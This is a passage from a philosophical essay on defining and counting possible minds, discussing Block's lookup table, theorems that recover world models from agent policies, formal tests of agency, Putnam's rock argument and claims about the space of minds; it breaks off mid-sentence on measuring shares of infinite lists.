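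Friedberg's theorem shows that a person counting minds can avoid duplicates without being able to recognise them. The total is infinite either way. Each computable policy appears exactly once in the list, but so does every computable function that fails to give an action for some history, and no program can pick out the policies. An entry's number also depends on the order in which the procedure lists the functions, so we can't learn anything about a mind from it.

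The theorem doesn't hold for every rule about what counts as the same. Suppose two sets of numbers count as the same whenever they differ in only finitely many members. *Noncomputable Spectral Sets* shows that no program can then list, without repeats, all the sets that programs can generate. A rule that ignored finitely many differences in behaviour between programs could have the same problem.

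Doyle's isomorphism classes face a similar limit. Calvert and Knight (2008), in *Classification From a Computable Viewpoint*, treat a list with exactly one entry for each isomorphism class as one sign that mathematicians have classified a family of structures. They allow the list to be produced by methods much stronger than any computer. Vector spaces over the rational numbers have such a list, because a single number, the dimension, identifies each class. *The isomorphism problem for classes of computable fields* proves that even these methods can't produce one for computable fields, which are number systems with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Since Doyle counts the natural numbers as a possible mind, he has to count these fields too. His classification of all possible minds therefore can't be such a list, although a narrower range of minds might have one.

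## Is behaviour enough to make a program a mind?

The simplest rule is that any program that does well enough across many environments is a mind. Yampolskiy defines a mind as "an instantiated intelligence with a knowledgebase about its environment", and he takes the meaning of "intelligence" from Shane Legg, who with Hutter defined it as success across environments. The intelligence requirement is therefore about behaviour. The knowledgebase requirement seems to be about what is inside the program, though that depends on what "knowledge" means.

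Which programs count as minds depends on the choice of pass mark and environments. If the only environments are *Right* and *Switch*, with equal weights, a pass mark of 0.45 admits "always press R", which scores 0.5, but excludes the repeat-or-change policy, which scores about 0.42 even though it responds to the lamp. A wider range of environments would correct this. However, under any pass mark, two programs with the same policy pass or fail together, and the philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that this is a mistake.

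### Block's lookup table

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time and tries to tell which is which. Judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore replaces the judge's verdict with a stricter standard, which defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, and he says "capacity" so that people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid still qualify.

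He then describes a machine that meets the standard:

1. People can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, so there are finitely many possible hour-long conversations.
2. A team of programmers with unlimited time writes one sensible reply to every remark the judge could make at every point. They might give the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. The machine stores all this as a branching tree. When the judge types a remark, the machine follows the matching branch and prints the stored reply.
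4. The machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge types, so it meets the standard.
5. But it only looks things up, and Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
6. The capacity for sensible behaviour is therefore not enough for intelligence.

Block calls his conclusion psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. On this view, minds can still work differently from ours. Block imagines Martians who act like us but process information very differently, and says that only a chauvinist would deny them intelligence. His argument applies to robots as well as to programs that converse by typing. If a robot's senses deliver finitely many possible signals in a given time, programmers could store a response to every sequence of them. The agents in this report have finitely many percepts, so the argument applies to them too.

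The argument depends mainly on step 5. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The man's brilliant play is no evidence of his own intelligence, and the machine's answers likewise show its programmers' intelligence rather than its own. But Block adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident, without programmers. His real reason is that its processing is too simple. He says that it lacks a certain "richness", and admits that he can't say much about what that is. It is hard to deny that this machine is unintelligent, but no one can use richness to sort programs into minds and non-minds until someone defines it.

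*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. The machine's lookup table runs out after an hour, which is one obvious difference from human behaviour. Block answers that people have a limit too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years.

### Does the size of the table matter?

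For the agent with two buttons and a lamp, a table needs one entry for each sequence of percepts that can come before a press. For 100 steps, that is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁹⁹ = 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 entries, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At one bit per entry, the table would fill about 160 quadrillion one-terabyte drives. One such table gives the same presses over those 100 steps as Repeater, which takes a few lines of code.

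The numbers are far larger for conversation. Block cites an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences in an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. The tree is smaller because it stores only one reply to each sequence of the judge's remarks, but it still has about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches if the judge types half the sentences.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, discusses a reply that Searle's critics had made based on these numbers. The giant table may well understand nothing, but it is a philosophical fiction that couldn't fit in the observable universe. A compact, fast program that passed the same test would be different, because to explain its compactness we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. On this view, the table fails to be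 a mind because its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, while the resources a real mind needs grow only polynomially (like n² or n³ rather than 2ⁿ). Aaronson finds this view extremely interesting but takes no position on it. He draws a more modest conclusion from the table. Since it is finite, a computer could in principle pass any Turing test of fixed length, so people who say that computers can't pass must base their argument on the resources required.

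*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) also argues that such tables are irrelevant to the study of minds, because with enough memory one can reduce the computing to a minimum.

Counting supports part of the complexity reply. Almost all of the lamp agent's policies over 100 steps have no short program, even if "short" means up to a million bits, just as almost all long strings of coin tosses have none. A policy that does have a program that short must contain some regularity. But the regularity need not involve concepts or reasoning, since "always press L" is as regular as a policy can be and involves neither.

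Block had already answered the objection about size. A claim about what intelligence is has to hold in every possible case, so his machine only needs to be logically possible, even if nobody could build it. This answer is particularly strong against a catalogue of possible minds. Yampolskiy's list has no upper limit on program length, and some of his delayed minds would need longer than the age of the universe to take a single step. Yampolskiy therefore can't leave out Block's machine for being impractical.

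A definition could still include a limit on resources, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block. Block replies that this concedes his point, because the limit is a condition on how the program produces its behaviour. He also asks what the limit would require:

- If a mind must avoid exponential growth altogether, humans may fail, since our brains may only put it off for long enough to get by.
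- If a mind need only put it off, small tables pass. One megabyte holds a complete table for 22 steps of the lamp.

The requirement to avoid exponential growth also makes sense only for programs that can take tests of any length, not for one built for a single fixed length. Aaronson doubts that the Turing test can be made arbitrarily long, because humans have a finite capacity for conversation.

Block gives another example that avoids the limit. A computer tracks every particle in your body and works out what your fingers would type. Each extra hour takes about as much computation as the last, so there is no combinatorial explosion. Block thinks the computer is arguably not intelligent, though he admits he lacks the space to argue this fully. This example is much less convincing than the table, because Yampolskiy counts accurate simulations of people as minds, and a reader who agrees with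 him will see no reason to make an exception here.

### Recovering a model of the world from behaviour

The other half of Yampolskiy's definition requires knowledge of the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem that gives this requirement one exact meaning. Researchers use the term "world model" loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes video generators and learned simulators under it. In the theorem, a world model is a set of estimates of the probability that each action, taken in each state, leads to each next state.

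The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The probabilities never change.
- The agent's policy takes a goal as well as a history, and never chooses at random.
- For every goal with up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

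A goal can be a sequence, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between sequences. The number n is the goal's depth, and δ is the failure rate. If P is the true probability of some transition, the policy alone determines an estimate of P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when n = 101 and about 0.007 when n = 10,001. If the guarantee holds for deep enough goals, even an agent that fails often must encode an accurate model in its policy.

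The recovery works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pressing R lights the lamp with probability 0.7 and pressing L lights it with probability 0.2. A questioner who doesn't know these numbers can find the 0.7 by giving the agent an either-or goal. The agent's first press commits it to one side of the bet. If it presses L, the lamp must then light at most r times in ten further presses of R, and if it presses R, the lamp must light more than r times.

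When r is 0, the agent should bet on "more than r", and when r is 10, it should bet on "at most r". The chance of at most 6 lightings is 0.35 and the chance of at most 7 is 0.62, so an agent that always takes the better bet switches sides when r reaches 7. Its first presses for r = 0 to 10 are RRRRRRRLLLL. An optimal agent gives this pattern only if the lamp's probability of lighting on each press is between about 0.65 and 0.74. Bets over more presses narrow this range, while an imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which widens it. The questioner only reads off what the policy would do first, so nobody has to run the lamp.

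By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the next step can be optimal while its policy puts no useful bound on any of the probabilities. To light the lamp at once, for example, it only has to pick the better button. Their theorem also avoids a weakness of the 1970 "good regulator theorem", which is often taken to mean that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. They point out that the "model" in that theorem could be a policy that does the same thing in every state.

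They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

### A lookup table also contains a world model

The questioner never looks inside the program, so a lookup table with the right entries satisfies the theorem as well as any other program. For the lamp, the eleven letters RRRRRRRLLLL and the instruction "then keep pressing R" are enough to answer all the bets about R. The questioner gets the same estimate from these as from an agent that has studied the lamp for years. A table for every goal of depth n would be enormous, but the proof uses only n either-or goals for each probability.

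Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it, and that the theorem supports no deeper claim about what the agent knows. But they also write that such an agent "must have learned" the model. The theorem doesn't establish this, because whether an agent learned something depends on its past. A programmer could have typed the eleven letters, and eleven coin tosses would produce them with probability 1 in 2,048. The conference version has the stronger title *General agents need world models*, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the result as proof that any agent that can generalise broadly enough must have learned a world model.

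This reading is reasonable for agents that people actually train. The forum post *what environment properties select agents for world modeling* points out that an infinite table could imitate an agent perfectly, but that real machine-learning models have limited memory. But then the memory limit, rather than the theorem, excludes the table.

The theorem is also about many goals in one environment, while Legg and Hutter's measure is about many environments. An agent that has just entered an unfamiliar environment can't yet have a policy that reveals the environment's probabilities, however good the agent is at learning them.

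### What later papers add

Several papers from 2026 relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose at random, if δ is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin for every bet, and its choices would reveal nothing. For agents that don't choose at random, the paper also simplifies the bets, which are on whether an action will succeed r times in a row or fail s times in a row.

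*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to do well only on average over the bets. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to require less than a guarantee for every goal. It proves that, for any fixed success rate, an imperfect agent that looks only at the goal and the current state will fall below that rate on some deep enough goal. The paper therefore assesses the agent's model one transition at a time. Its procedure checks each estimate against the true probability, so only someone who already knows the environment can carry it out.

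The result is less robust when the agent can't see the whole state. Cifuentes proves a version for this case, but his goals refer to the real state of the environment, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, the probabilities can't be inferred even from an optimal policy. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, recover a model of the observations instead, but they assume that the questioner can reset the environment to recreate a history.

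Being good at a single task implies much less knowledge. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) prove that if we start out knowing nothing about an environment with n states and m actions, learning which policy is optimal for one reward function gives us exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. For a lamp with two states and two buttons, that is two bits, one for the best button when the lamp is dark and one for when it is lit. They state that their result does not establish what form a world model must take inside an agent.

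Nayebi proves a theorem about memory that comes closer to a condition on the program. If two histories call for opposite and confident bets, an agent whose memory is the same after both must do badly on at least one of them. Any program with the repeat-or-change policy, for example, has to keep track of whether the lamp has stayed dark an even or an odd number of times, as Repeater and Counter both do. Nayebi also proves that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same bets and their memories make no unnecessary distinctions, the memories match up to relabelling. But the memory requirement doesn't exclude lookup tables either, because a table indexed by the entire history meets it trivially by keeping every distinction. And as Nayebi notes, no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that the goals never test.

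A second paper that Richens co-wrote, *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026), does look inside the agent. It recovers a world model from Q-values, which are an agent's estimates of how much reward each action will eventually bring. In one experiment, the experimenters trained an agent to control a simulated arm, using only goals about position. They then extracted its world model and trained new policies entirely inside it, and these were close to optimal on goals about velocity. The method would work on a table that stored Q-values but not on one that stored only actions, so it detects a kind of stored information rather than the richness that Block had in mind.

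### Conditions on policies and conditions on programs

A condition applies to a policy if any two programs with the same policy must either both meet it or both fail it. Otherwise it applies only to the program.

| Condition for being a mind | Applies to | Can a giant table pass? | Resulting set of minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above a pass mark | Policy | Yes | Every program with a passing policy |
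| A questioner can recover a world model from its choices | Policy | Yes | Every program with such a policy |
| Some program with the same policy is at most L bits long | Policy | Yes, if a short program does the same | Finitely many policies, each with infinitely many programs |
| The program itself is at most L bits long | Program | No | Finitely many programs, including small tables |
| The program works in a certain way | Program | No, if the condition rules out mere lookup | Some programs with a given policy but not others |

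No pass mark on Legg and Hutter's measure can exclude tables, because policies with memorised answers can come close to any score that a policy can reach. Requiring a mind's policy to have a short program doesn't exclude a giant table that copies Repeater, because Repeater is a short program for the same policy. To exclude the table, the limit has to apply to the length of the table's own text. That leaves only finitely many minds, as does a limit on the size of a mind's body.

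Requiring a mind to work in a certain way can still leave infinitely many minds, but it limits the rules we can use to decide whether two programs are the same mind. If Block is right, a lookup table that isn't a mind could have the same policy as a person, so "same policy, same mind" can't be correct for all programs. A list with one entry per policy, like the one Friedberg's method gives, would then be a list of behaviours, some of which belong to both minds and non-minds. The requirement also assumes that there is a fact about how a program works, but this may depend on how an observer divides the program into parts.

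Yampolskiy's definition leaves open whether a mind must meet conditions on its behaviour or on its internal workings. If intelligence is a score and knowledge is whatever a questioner can recover from an agent's choices, both halves of the definition apply to policies, and a large enough lookup table is on his list of minds. To exclude it, he would have to specify what knowledge consists of inside a program, which his definition doesn't do.

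## Is being an agent a fact about the program or about the description?

People may attribute knowledge, beliefs and goals to a system because the attribution gives them useful information about it, rather than because knowledge is a particular component of the program. Doyle's view that minds are theory-relative fits this idea. But a list of minds then needs a rule for when an attribution is correct, because otherwise anyone could add any program to the list.

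### One mental quality at a time

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy considered beliefs, wants and intentions separately instead of asking whether a machine has a mind, because the machines of his day had only a few such qualities, which differed from machine to machine. He called an ascription legitimate if it gives the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine.

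McCarthy's simplest case is a thermostat with only three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He thought it legitimate but hardly useful to describe a thermostat this way, since anyone can understand one without doing so. He added that the beliefs vary less across all possible thermostats than the mechanisms do. Someone classifying thermostats could therefore group them by their beliefs even when they have no parts in common.

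McCarthy argues that ascribing beliefs to a program can be useful even to someone who has its complete listing, because the program's current state may be hard to observe and a simulation may run a billion times too slowly. He imagines robots built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a simple rule. The robots know all the physics of their world and its starting position, but they can't calculate what their neighbours will do next, because any simulation they run is slower than the world itself. McCarthy claims, without proof, that a successful robot would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the others.

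Several sets of beliefs might fit one machine. McCarthy prefers sets that are consistent and make the machine's actions serve its goals. He also prefers small sets, so he ascribes no beliefs to a stone. On his account, a machine believes something only if all the reasonably good sets include that belief. He expects seriously competing sets to be rare, just as a long cryptogram almost never has two different solutions that both make sense.

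### Dennett's test

Dennett's "intentional stance" is a way of predicting a system by working out what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), he counts any system that people can predict and explain this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". Block's lookup table therefore counts as one, since its conversation is as predictable as Aunt Bertha's.

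If a system counts as an agent whenever the intentional stance predicts its behavior, then nearly everything is an agent, because we can predict that a rock will stay where it is by saying it "wants" to. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes a stricter version, in which the intentional stance has to be the most efficient way to predict the system. A falling stone fails this version because Newton's laws explain why its path is a parabola, and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't.

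In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett asks whether describing behaviour in terms of goals unifies what a mechanical account would treat as unrelated. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many signals, and physiology is unlikely to show what these have in common. A simple thermostat closes its switch the same way every time, so the mechanical account already unifies its behaviour.

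Efficiency seems to depend on who is making the prediction. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, reduces this dependence by counting a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full listing, whether or not anyone finds that description.

### Calculating the probability of an agent

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that links situations to actions, and an agent by a goal that it pursues with some rate of error. If an observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

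P(agent) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed actions averaged over the goals on the observer's list, and D is their probability averaged over the device rules.

The test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right. A device's move depends only on its previous move and on what is in the cell ahead. An agent tries to reach one of the balloons.

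Suppose the triangle is facing right in a straight corridor and moves right six times. The magenta balloon is ahead of it, and the other three balloons are behind it.

- **Device.** The situation is the same at every step, but the observer doesn't know in advance how a device responds to it. The first move to the right has probability 1/4. As the evidence builds up, the next ones have probabilities 2/5, 3/6, 4/7, 5/8 and 6/9. Multiplying these gives D = 1/84, or about 0.012.
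- **Agent.** If the goal is the magenta balloon, every move is the best one. The observer doesn't know the error rate, so the probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 6/7, which multiply to 1/7. This goal has a quarter of the weight and the others add almost nothing, so A is about 0.036.

The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 0.75. If the corridor bends, so that the triangle moves right three times and then up three times, the probability rises to about 0.97. This is because the goal explains both halves of the route, but if the triangle is a device, the observer now has to learn its response to each of three different situations.

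Orseau and colleagues ran the comparison on several longer paths. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

| Path of the triangle | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Follows the walls | Device | About 100 billion to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would do | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
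| Heads for one balloon, then for another | Agent, if goals can change | About 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

These verdicts match what most people would say about the first four paths. The changing goal is less clear-cut, because the odds favor the device description by about a trillion to 1 if the observer assumes that an agent keeps one goal throughout. Both descriptions of the random path are poor, and the odds show only which is less bad.

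### Changing the list of goals

The list of goals matters just as much. With twenty balloons instead of four, nineteen of them behind the triangle, the six steps along the straight corridor give a probability of only 0.38.

Adding one goal can reverse a verdict. The general formula allows goals that depend on the whole history, so an observer could add "make the next move of the circle" as a fifth goal. Each of the 25 circling moves is then the best move for that goal, which makes A at least 1/5 × 1/26, or about 0.008, while D is about 0.000000015. The formula now classifies the circling triangle as an agent, at odds of about 500,000 to 1.

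An observer can resist this by giving complicated goals less weight. If the weight halves with every bit in the goal's description, the observer again favors the device description once the circling goal takes more than 21 bits to describe. But then the verdict depends on the language in which the observer describes goals.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that such a goal always exists. For every deterministic policy, some combination of goal and environment makes that policy the only best one. For example, the environment can permanently remove all chance of success after any other action, so "always press L" is the perfect policy for an agent that believes a single press of R would ruin everything. McGregor and his co-authors see this as a challenge for behavioural tests such as the one in *Agents and Devices*. They doubt that attributing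 such goals would often be fruitful, but their framework can't yet rank the fruitful attributions above the rest. The theorem also means that McCarthy's rival ascriptions always exist, so his preference for small sets of beliefs has to exclude nearly all of them.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking a system's internal dynamics instead of comparing predictions. A system passes if its internal states change as a rational agent's beliefs would and its actions are the best ones given those beliefs. Someone still has to specify the problem that the system is supposedly solving.

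The result also depends on how devices are weighted. Suppose a device's weight halves with every bit of its program. Some device programs are general-purpose planners with a goal written in, and these behave exactly as agents do. However long the observer watches, they can therefore never favor the agent description by more than a fixed factor, set by the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing devices for computing time as well. But agents then incur no penalty for their planning, and everything may look like an agent, so they add a penalty for long goals.

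### The four parts of a reference frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency requires choices like these. They claim that each of four properties an agent should have depends on a separate commitment. Together, the four commitments make up a reference frame.

| Property | What the frame settles | A case that could go either way |
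|---|---|---|
| The agent has a boundary | What is inside it | A stick in someone's hand may or may not be part of the person |
| It is the source of its actions | Which variables count as causes | A wall hit by a wrecking ball "acts" by falling over |
| It has a goal | What makes a goal meaningful | A broken thermostat stuck at 20° may have the goal of 20° |
| It adapts its actions | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule never changes |

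The argument is strongest for goals. A reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, so behaviour alone can't determine a system's goals. To infer them, researchers have to add a principle that doesn't come from the behaviour, such as a preference for simple goals.

It gives weaker support to the claim that the choice of frame is "arbitrary", as Abel and colleagues call it. Several frames can be possible without being equally good. Speed also depends on a reference frame, but physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another and so agree about the motion. Abel and colleagues have no such conversion rules. They say they haven't yet defined frames mathematically and that how to choose one is an open question. They also examine the four properties one at a time. Failing one property is enough to stop a person from being an agent, but a rock is an agent only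 if it has all four in a single frame.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent relative to an explicit frame. A researcher must first state what counts as outside the system, which large-scale features count as objects, how far ahead to look and what policy maintains the system. Given these choices, a system is an agent if it can keep itself in a safe condition, its large-scale features are stable, and its actions can affect what is outside it. The paper compares systems only under matching choices. Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends on the choices, but two researchers who make the same ones should get the same answer.

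### A reply based on information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the perspective rather than of the system, so that it could no longer be an objective feature. This is a cost of the view, but it doesn't show that the view is false. Their alternative is a hierarchy of three classes:

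- Class I systems turn inputs directly into outputs and have no memory.
- Class II systems have a memory, but a fixed rule for using it.
- Class III systems change their own rule in response to their past outputs.

They propose that an agent must be in Class III, though not everything in Class III is an agent. To show that the classes are measurable, they fed signals into three simulated devices. A simple switch responded immediately. A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on past current, lagged by a constant amount. A memristor that slowly adjusted its own sensitivity had a lag that grew during the run.

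The classes are harder to apply than they appear in these simulations. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats under Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch on and off, under Class II. Their simulated "thermostatic switch" turns on and off on a timetable, regardless of its input, so it is a poor model of either kind of thermostat.

The line between Class II and Class III also depends on the description. Repeater, the lamp program that stores its next button and switches it whenever the lamp stays dark, is in Class II when described as a stored button and a fixed rule. We can also describe it as having two rules. After pressing L, it presses L again if the lamp is lit and R if the lamp is dark. After pressing R, it presses R again if the lamp is lit and L if the lamp is dark. Each press now selects the rule for the next cycle, which fits the equations for Class III. In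 general, a Class III system has a fixed procedure for changing its rule, so it becomes a Class II system if we count the changing rule as part of its memory. The hierarchy therefore needs a frame too, specifically the fourth commitment in Abel's table.

### Can a rock run any program?

All these tests assume there is a fact about which program a system runs. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that there isn't. As Shagrir reports Putnam's theorem, every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a rule for moving between them. Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

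For example, while the lamp stays dark, Repeater's stored button goes L, R, L, R. A rock warming in the sun passes through four different physical states in that time, which we can call a, b, c and d. If we define "storing L" as being in state a or c, and "storing R" as being in state b or d, the rock goes through Repeater's states in the right order. We can do the same for a run of any other finite automaton.

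Chalmers (1996) objects in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that states such as "a or c" lump together physical conditions that have nothing in common. He also objects that the rock doesn't satisfy the required conditionals. If the lamp had lit after the first press, Repeater would have kept L, but nothing about the rock makes it true that it would have gone from a to c. On Chalmers's account of implementation, a physical system must meet strong constraints to run a given automaton. The blog post *Causal Topology* (2019) explains the automata he uses, whose states have several components. To run one, a system needs separate parts that affect one another in the right way, and a single label for the whole rock doesn't provide them.

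Sloman likewise distinguishes a running machine, whose earlier states cause its later ones, from a sequence of events that merely mirrors a computation. A film of an abacus shows every position of the beads in the right order, but painting over a bead in one frame doesn't change the next frame.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that every open system goes through the trace of a given automaton's run over a finite period. Bishop denies that events which never happened can make the difference. This argument has some force for conscious experience, since it is odd for a feeling to depend on an input that never arrived, but much less for a list of programs, because a policy also covers histories that never occur. A rock that matches one run therefore does not necessarily match a policy.

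Millhouse (2021) offers a test of how well a system instantiates a pattern. The shorter the program that can translate the system's physical states into the pattern, the better the system instantiates it. One short rule about voltages translates a computer's states at every step, but translating the rock's states takes a table of arbitrary pairings that grows with the length of the run.

Even if a rock doesn't implement every automaton, a single system may implement several different ones at the same time. Shagrir argues that Chalmers's theory allows this. If implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind, one body could then have more than one mind.

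### Lists with and without a frame

Yampolskiy requires a mind to be instantiated. If Putnam were right, this requirement would not exclude any finite automaton, since a rock would instantiate them all. On Chalmers's account, the requirement does exclude some systems, but the number of minds in a body may still depend on how we divide it into parts.

If a mind must be an agent, the question "Is program number 5,000 a mind?" has no answer until someone supplies a frame, even when everyone agrees about which program is running. One solution is to list pairs of a program and a frame that admits it. Pairs are as easy to number as programs, provided every frame has a finite description. But each program then appears once for every frame that admits it, so the number of entries depends on how many frames there are as well as how many programs.

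Using a single frame avoids the repetition, and much of the formal work on agents already fixes part of that frame. The agent with two buttons has a boundary by definition, because its presses are its actions and the lamp is outside it. Once the boundary is fixed, changing the rest of the frame affects only whether we call the system an agent, not its policy or any world model that a questioner can recover from its choices.

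McCarthy's rule for beliefs suggests another list, containing only the programs that count as agents under every reasonable frame. A more generous list would require only one such frame. Both lists depend on which frames count as reasonable. Abel and colleagues hold that every policy fails to adapt by some standard, so if every standard is reasonable, the strict list is empty. If every goal and every standard of adaptation is reasonable, "always press L" has a goal and trivially counts as adapting to its inputs, so it belongs on the generous list.

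## What share of possible minds has a given property?

Several writers have drawn conclusions about minds from how many possible minds there are, without settling which programs count as minds. Some conclude only that a certain kind of mind exists, which a single example is enough to show. Others conclude that most possible minds are of a certain kind, which requires a way to measure shares, and nobody has found a neutral one.

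### A trillion bits

In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considers all the minds that a trillion bits or fewer can specify. He says that any claim about all of these minds has 2 to the trillionth power chances to be false, and that any claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. That number has about 301 billion digits. He concludes that people should stop saying what all minds do, or what no mind does, and look at how a particular mind is built.

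One counterexample refutes a claim about all minds, so the argument doesn't depend on what share of minds are counterexamples. Its doubtful step is to treat each mind as an independent chance of finding one. If the chances were independent, some mind would almost certainly break a given rule, even if each had only one chance in 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of doing so. But minds aren't independent draws. For example, no program solves the halting problem, and trillion-bit programs fail for the same reason as short ones. Padded copies of a program also increase the number of strings without adding new chances of a counterexample.

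The claim about existence has exceptions too. Over 40 steps, a table for the agent with two buttons and a lamp has 2⁴⁰ − 1 entries, or about 1.1 trillion. There are therefore about 2 to the power of 1.1 trillion policies, far more than there are programs of up to a trillion bits. Nearly all of these policies have no mind in Yudkowsky's set that follows them, although none is contradictory. Yudkowsky's wording allows for such exceptions, since he says only that some mind has "almost any" consistent property that a reader cares to imagine. A policy that a person can spell out as a procedure has a short program, so it is in the set.

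His warning is still good. Someone who says that no mind could want a certain thing needs to give an argument about how minds work. But the size of the exponent doesn't show that the claim is false.

### Are most minds more intelligent than people?

*Artificial Fun* makes the bolder claim that most possible minds are more intelligent than human minds. Its premises are that possible minds are the possible cognitive algorithms and that human minds can perform only a limited number of those algorithms.

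The premises imply that human minds are a small part of the whole, but not that the rest are more intelligent than us, because infinitely many programs are at or below our level. Yampolskiy's delayed minds are an example. A simulated person who pauses for a year after every step of computation is hardly more intelligent than an ordinary person, and there is another such mind for every longer pause. The conclusion would follow if only finitely many minds were at or below the human level, just as only finitely many positive whole numbers are at or below 100, but the delayed minds alone are infinitely many.

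One natural way of weighting policies evenly gives the opposite answer, that almost all policies are much worse than people at even the simplest task. For each history the lamp agent could face, a separate coin toss decides which button the policy presses. In the environment *Right*, where pressing R lights the lamp, a policy chosen this way presses R about half the time. Fewer than 2% of such policies light the lamp more than 60 times in the first 100 presses. A person would work out which button to press within a few tries and light the lamp close to 100 times.

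A defender of *Artificial Fun* could fairly object that these are hardly minds. The technical reason is that the coin-tossing method covers the uncountable set of all policies, computable or not, and gives the computable ones a total weight of zero. So it doesn't measure what share of programs beats a person.

### Minds that nobody can understand

Yampolskiy argues that some minds must be beyond human understanding. There are infinitely many minds, so some have far more possible states than others, while a human mind has only finitely many. He applies the pigeonhole principle (if ten letters go into nine pigeonholes, at least two must share one). A human mind can't have a separate state for every state of a much larger mind, so it can never fully understand that mind.

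This argument works only if understanding a mind takes one brain state for each of its states, which is a strange requirement. The lamp program Counter, which counts how often the lamp has stayed dark, has infinitely many states, yet people can understand it quickly. Elsewhere in the same paper, Yampolskiy says that one mind understands another's function if it can predict the other's output with high accuracy, and by that standard Counter is easy to understand.

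The argument is stronger if we count predictions instead. Suppose a brain has S possible states. After it studies another mind's program, it is in one of those states, and that state determines everything it will predict from then on. The brain can therefore make at most S different complete predictions, but there are infinitely many computable policies, so a person working without notes or a computer can perfectly predict only finitely many of them. The same is true of any other mind with finitely many states, however clever. Perfect prediction over an endless run is also a much higher standard than Yampolskiy's "high accuracy".

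### Why "most" needs a measure

On a finite list of minds, the share with a given property is the number that have it divided by the length of the list. The minds on an infinite list can't be weighted equally, because equal weights would never add up to 100%. Any weight above 0, however small, gives an infinite total, and a weight of 0 gives a total of 0.

The usual substitute is density. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) defines it by picking a number at random from 1 to N and finding the probability that the number belongs to the set. If this probability approaches a limit as N grows, that limit is the set's density. For example, the even numbers have a density of one half.

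But density depends on the order of the list. The list

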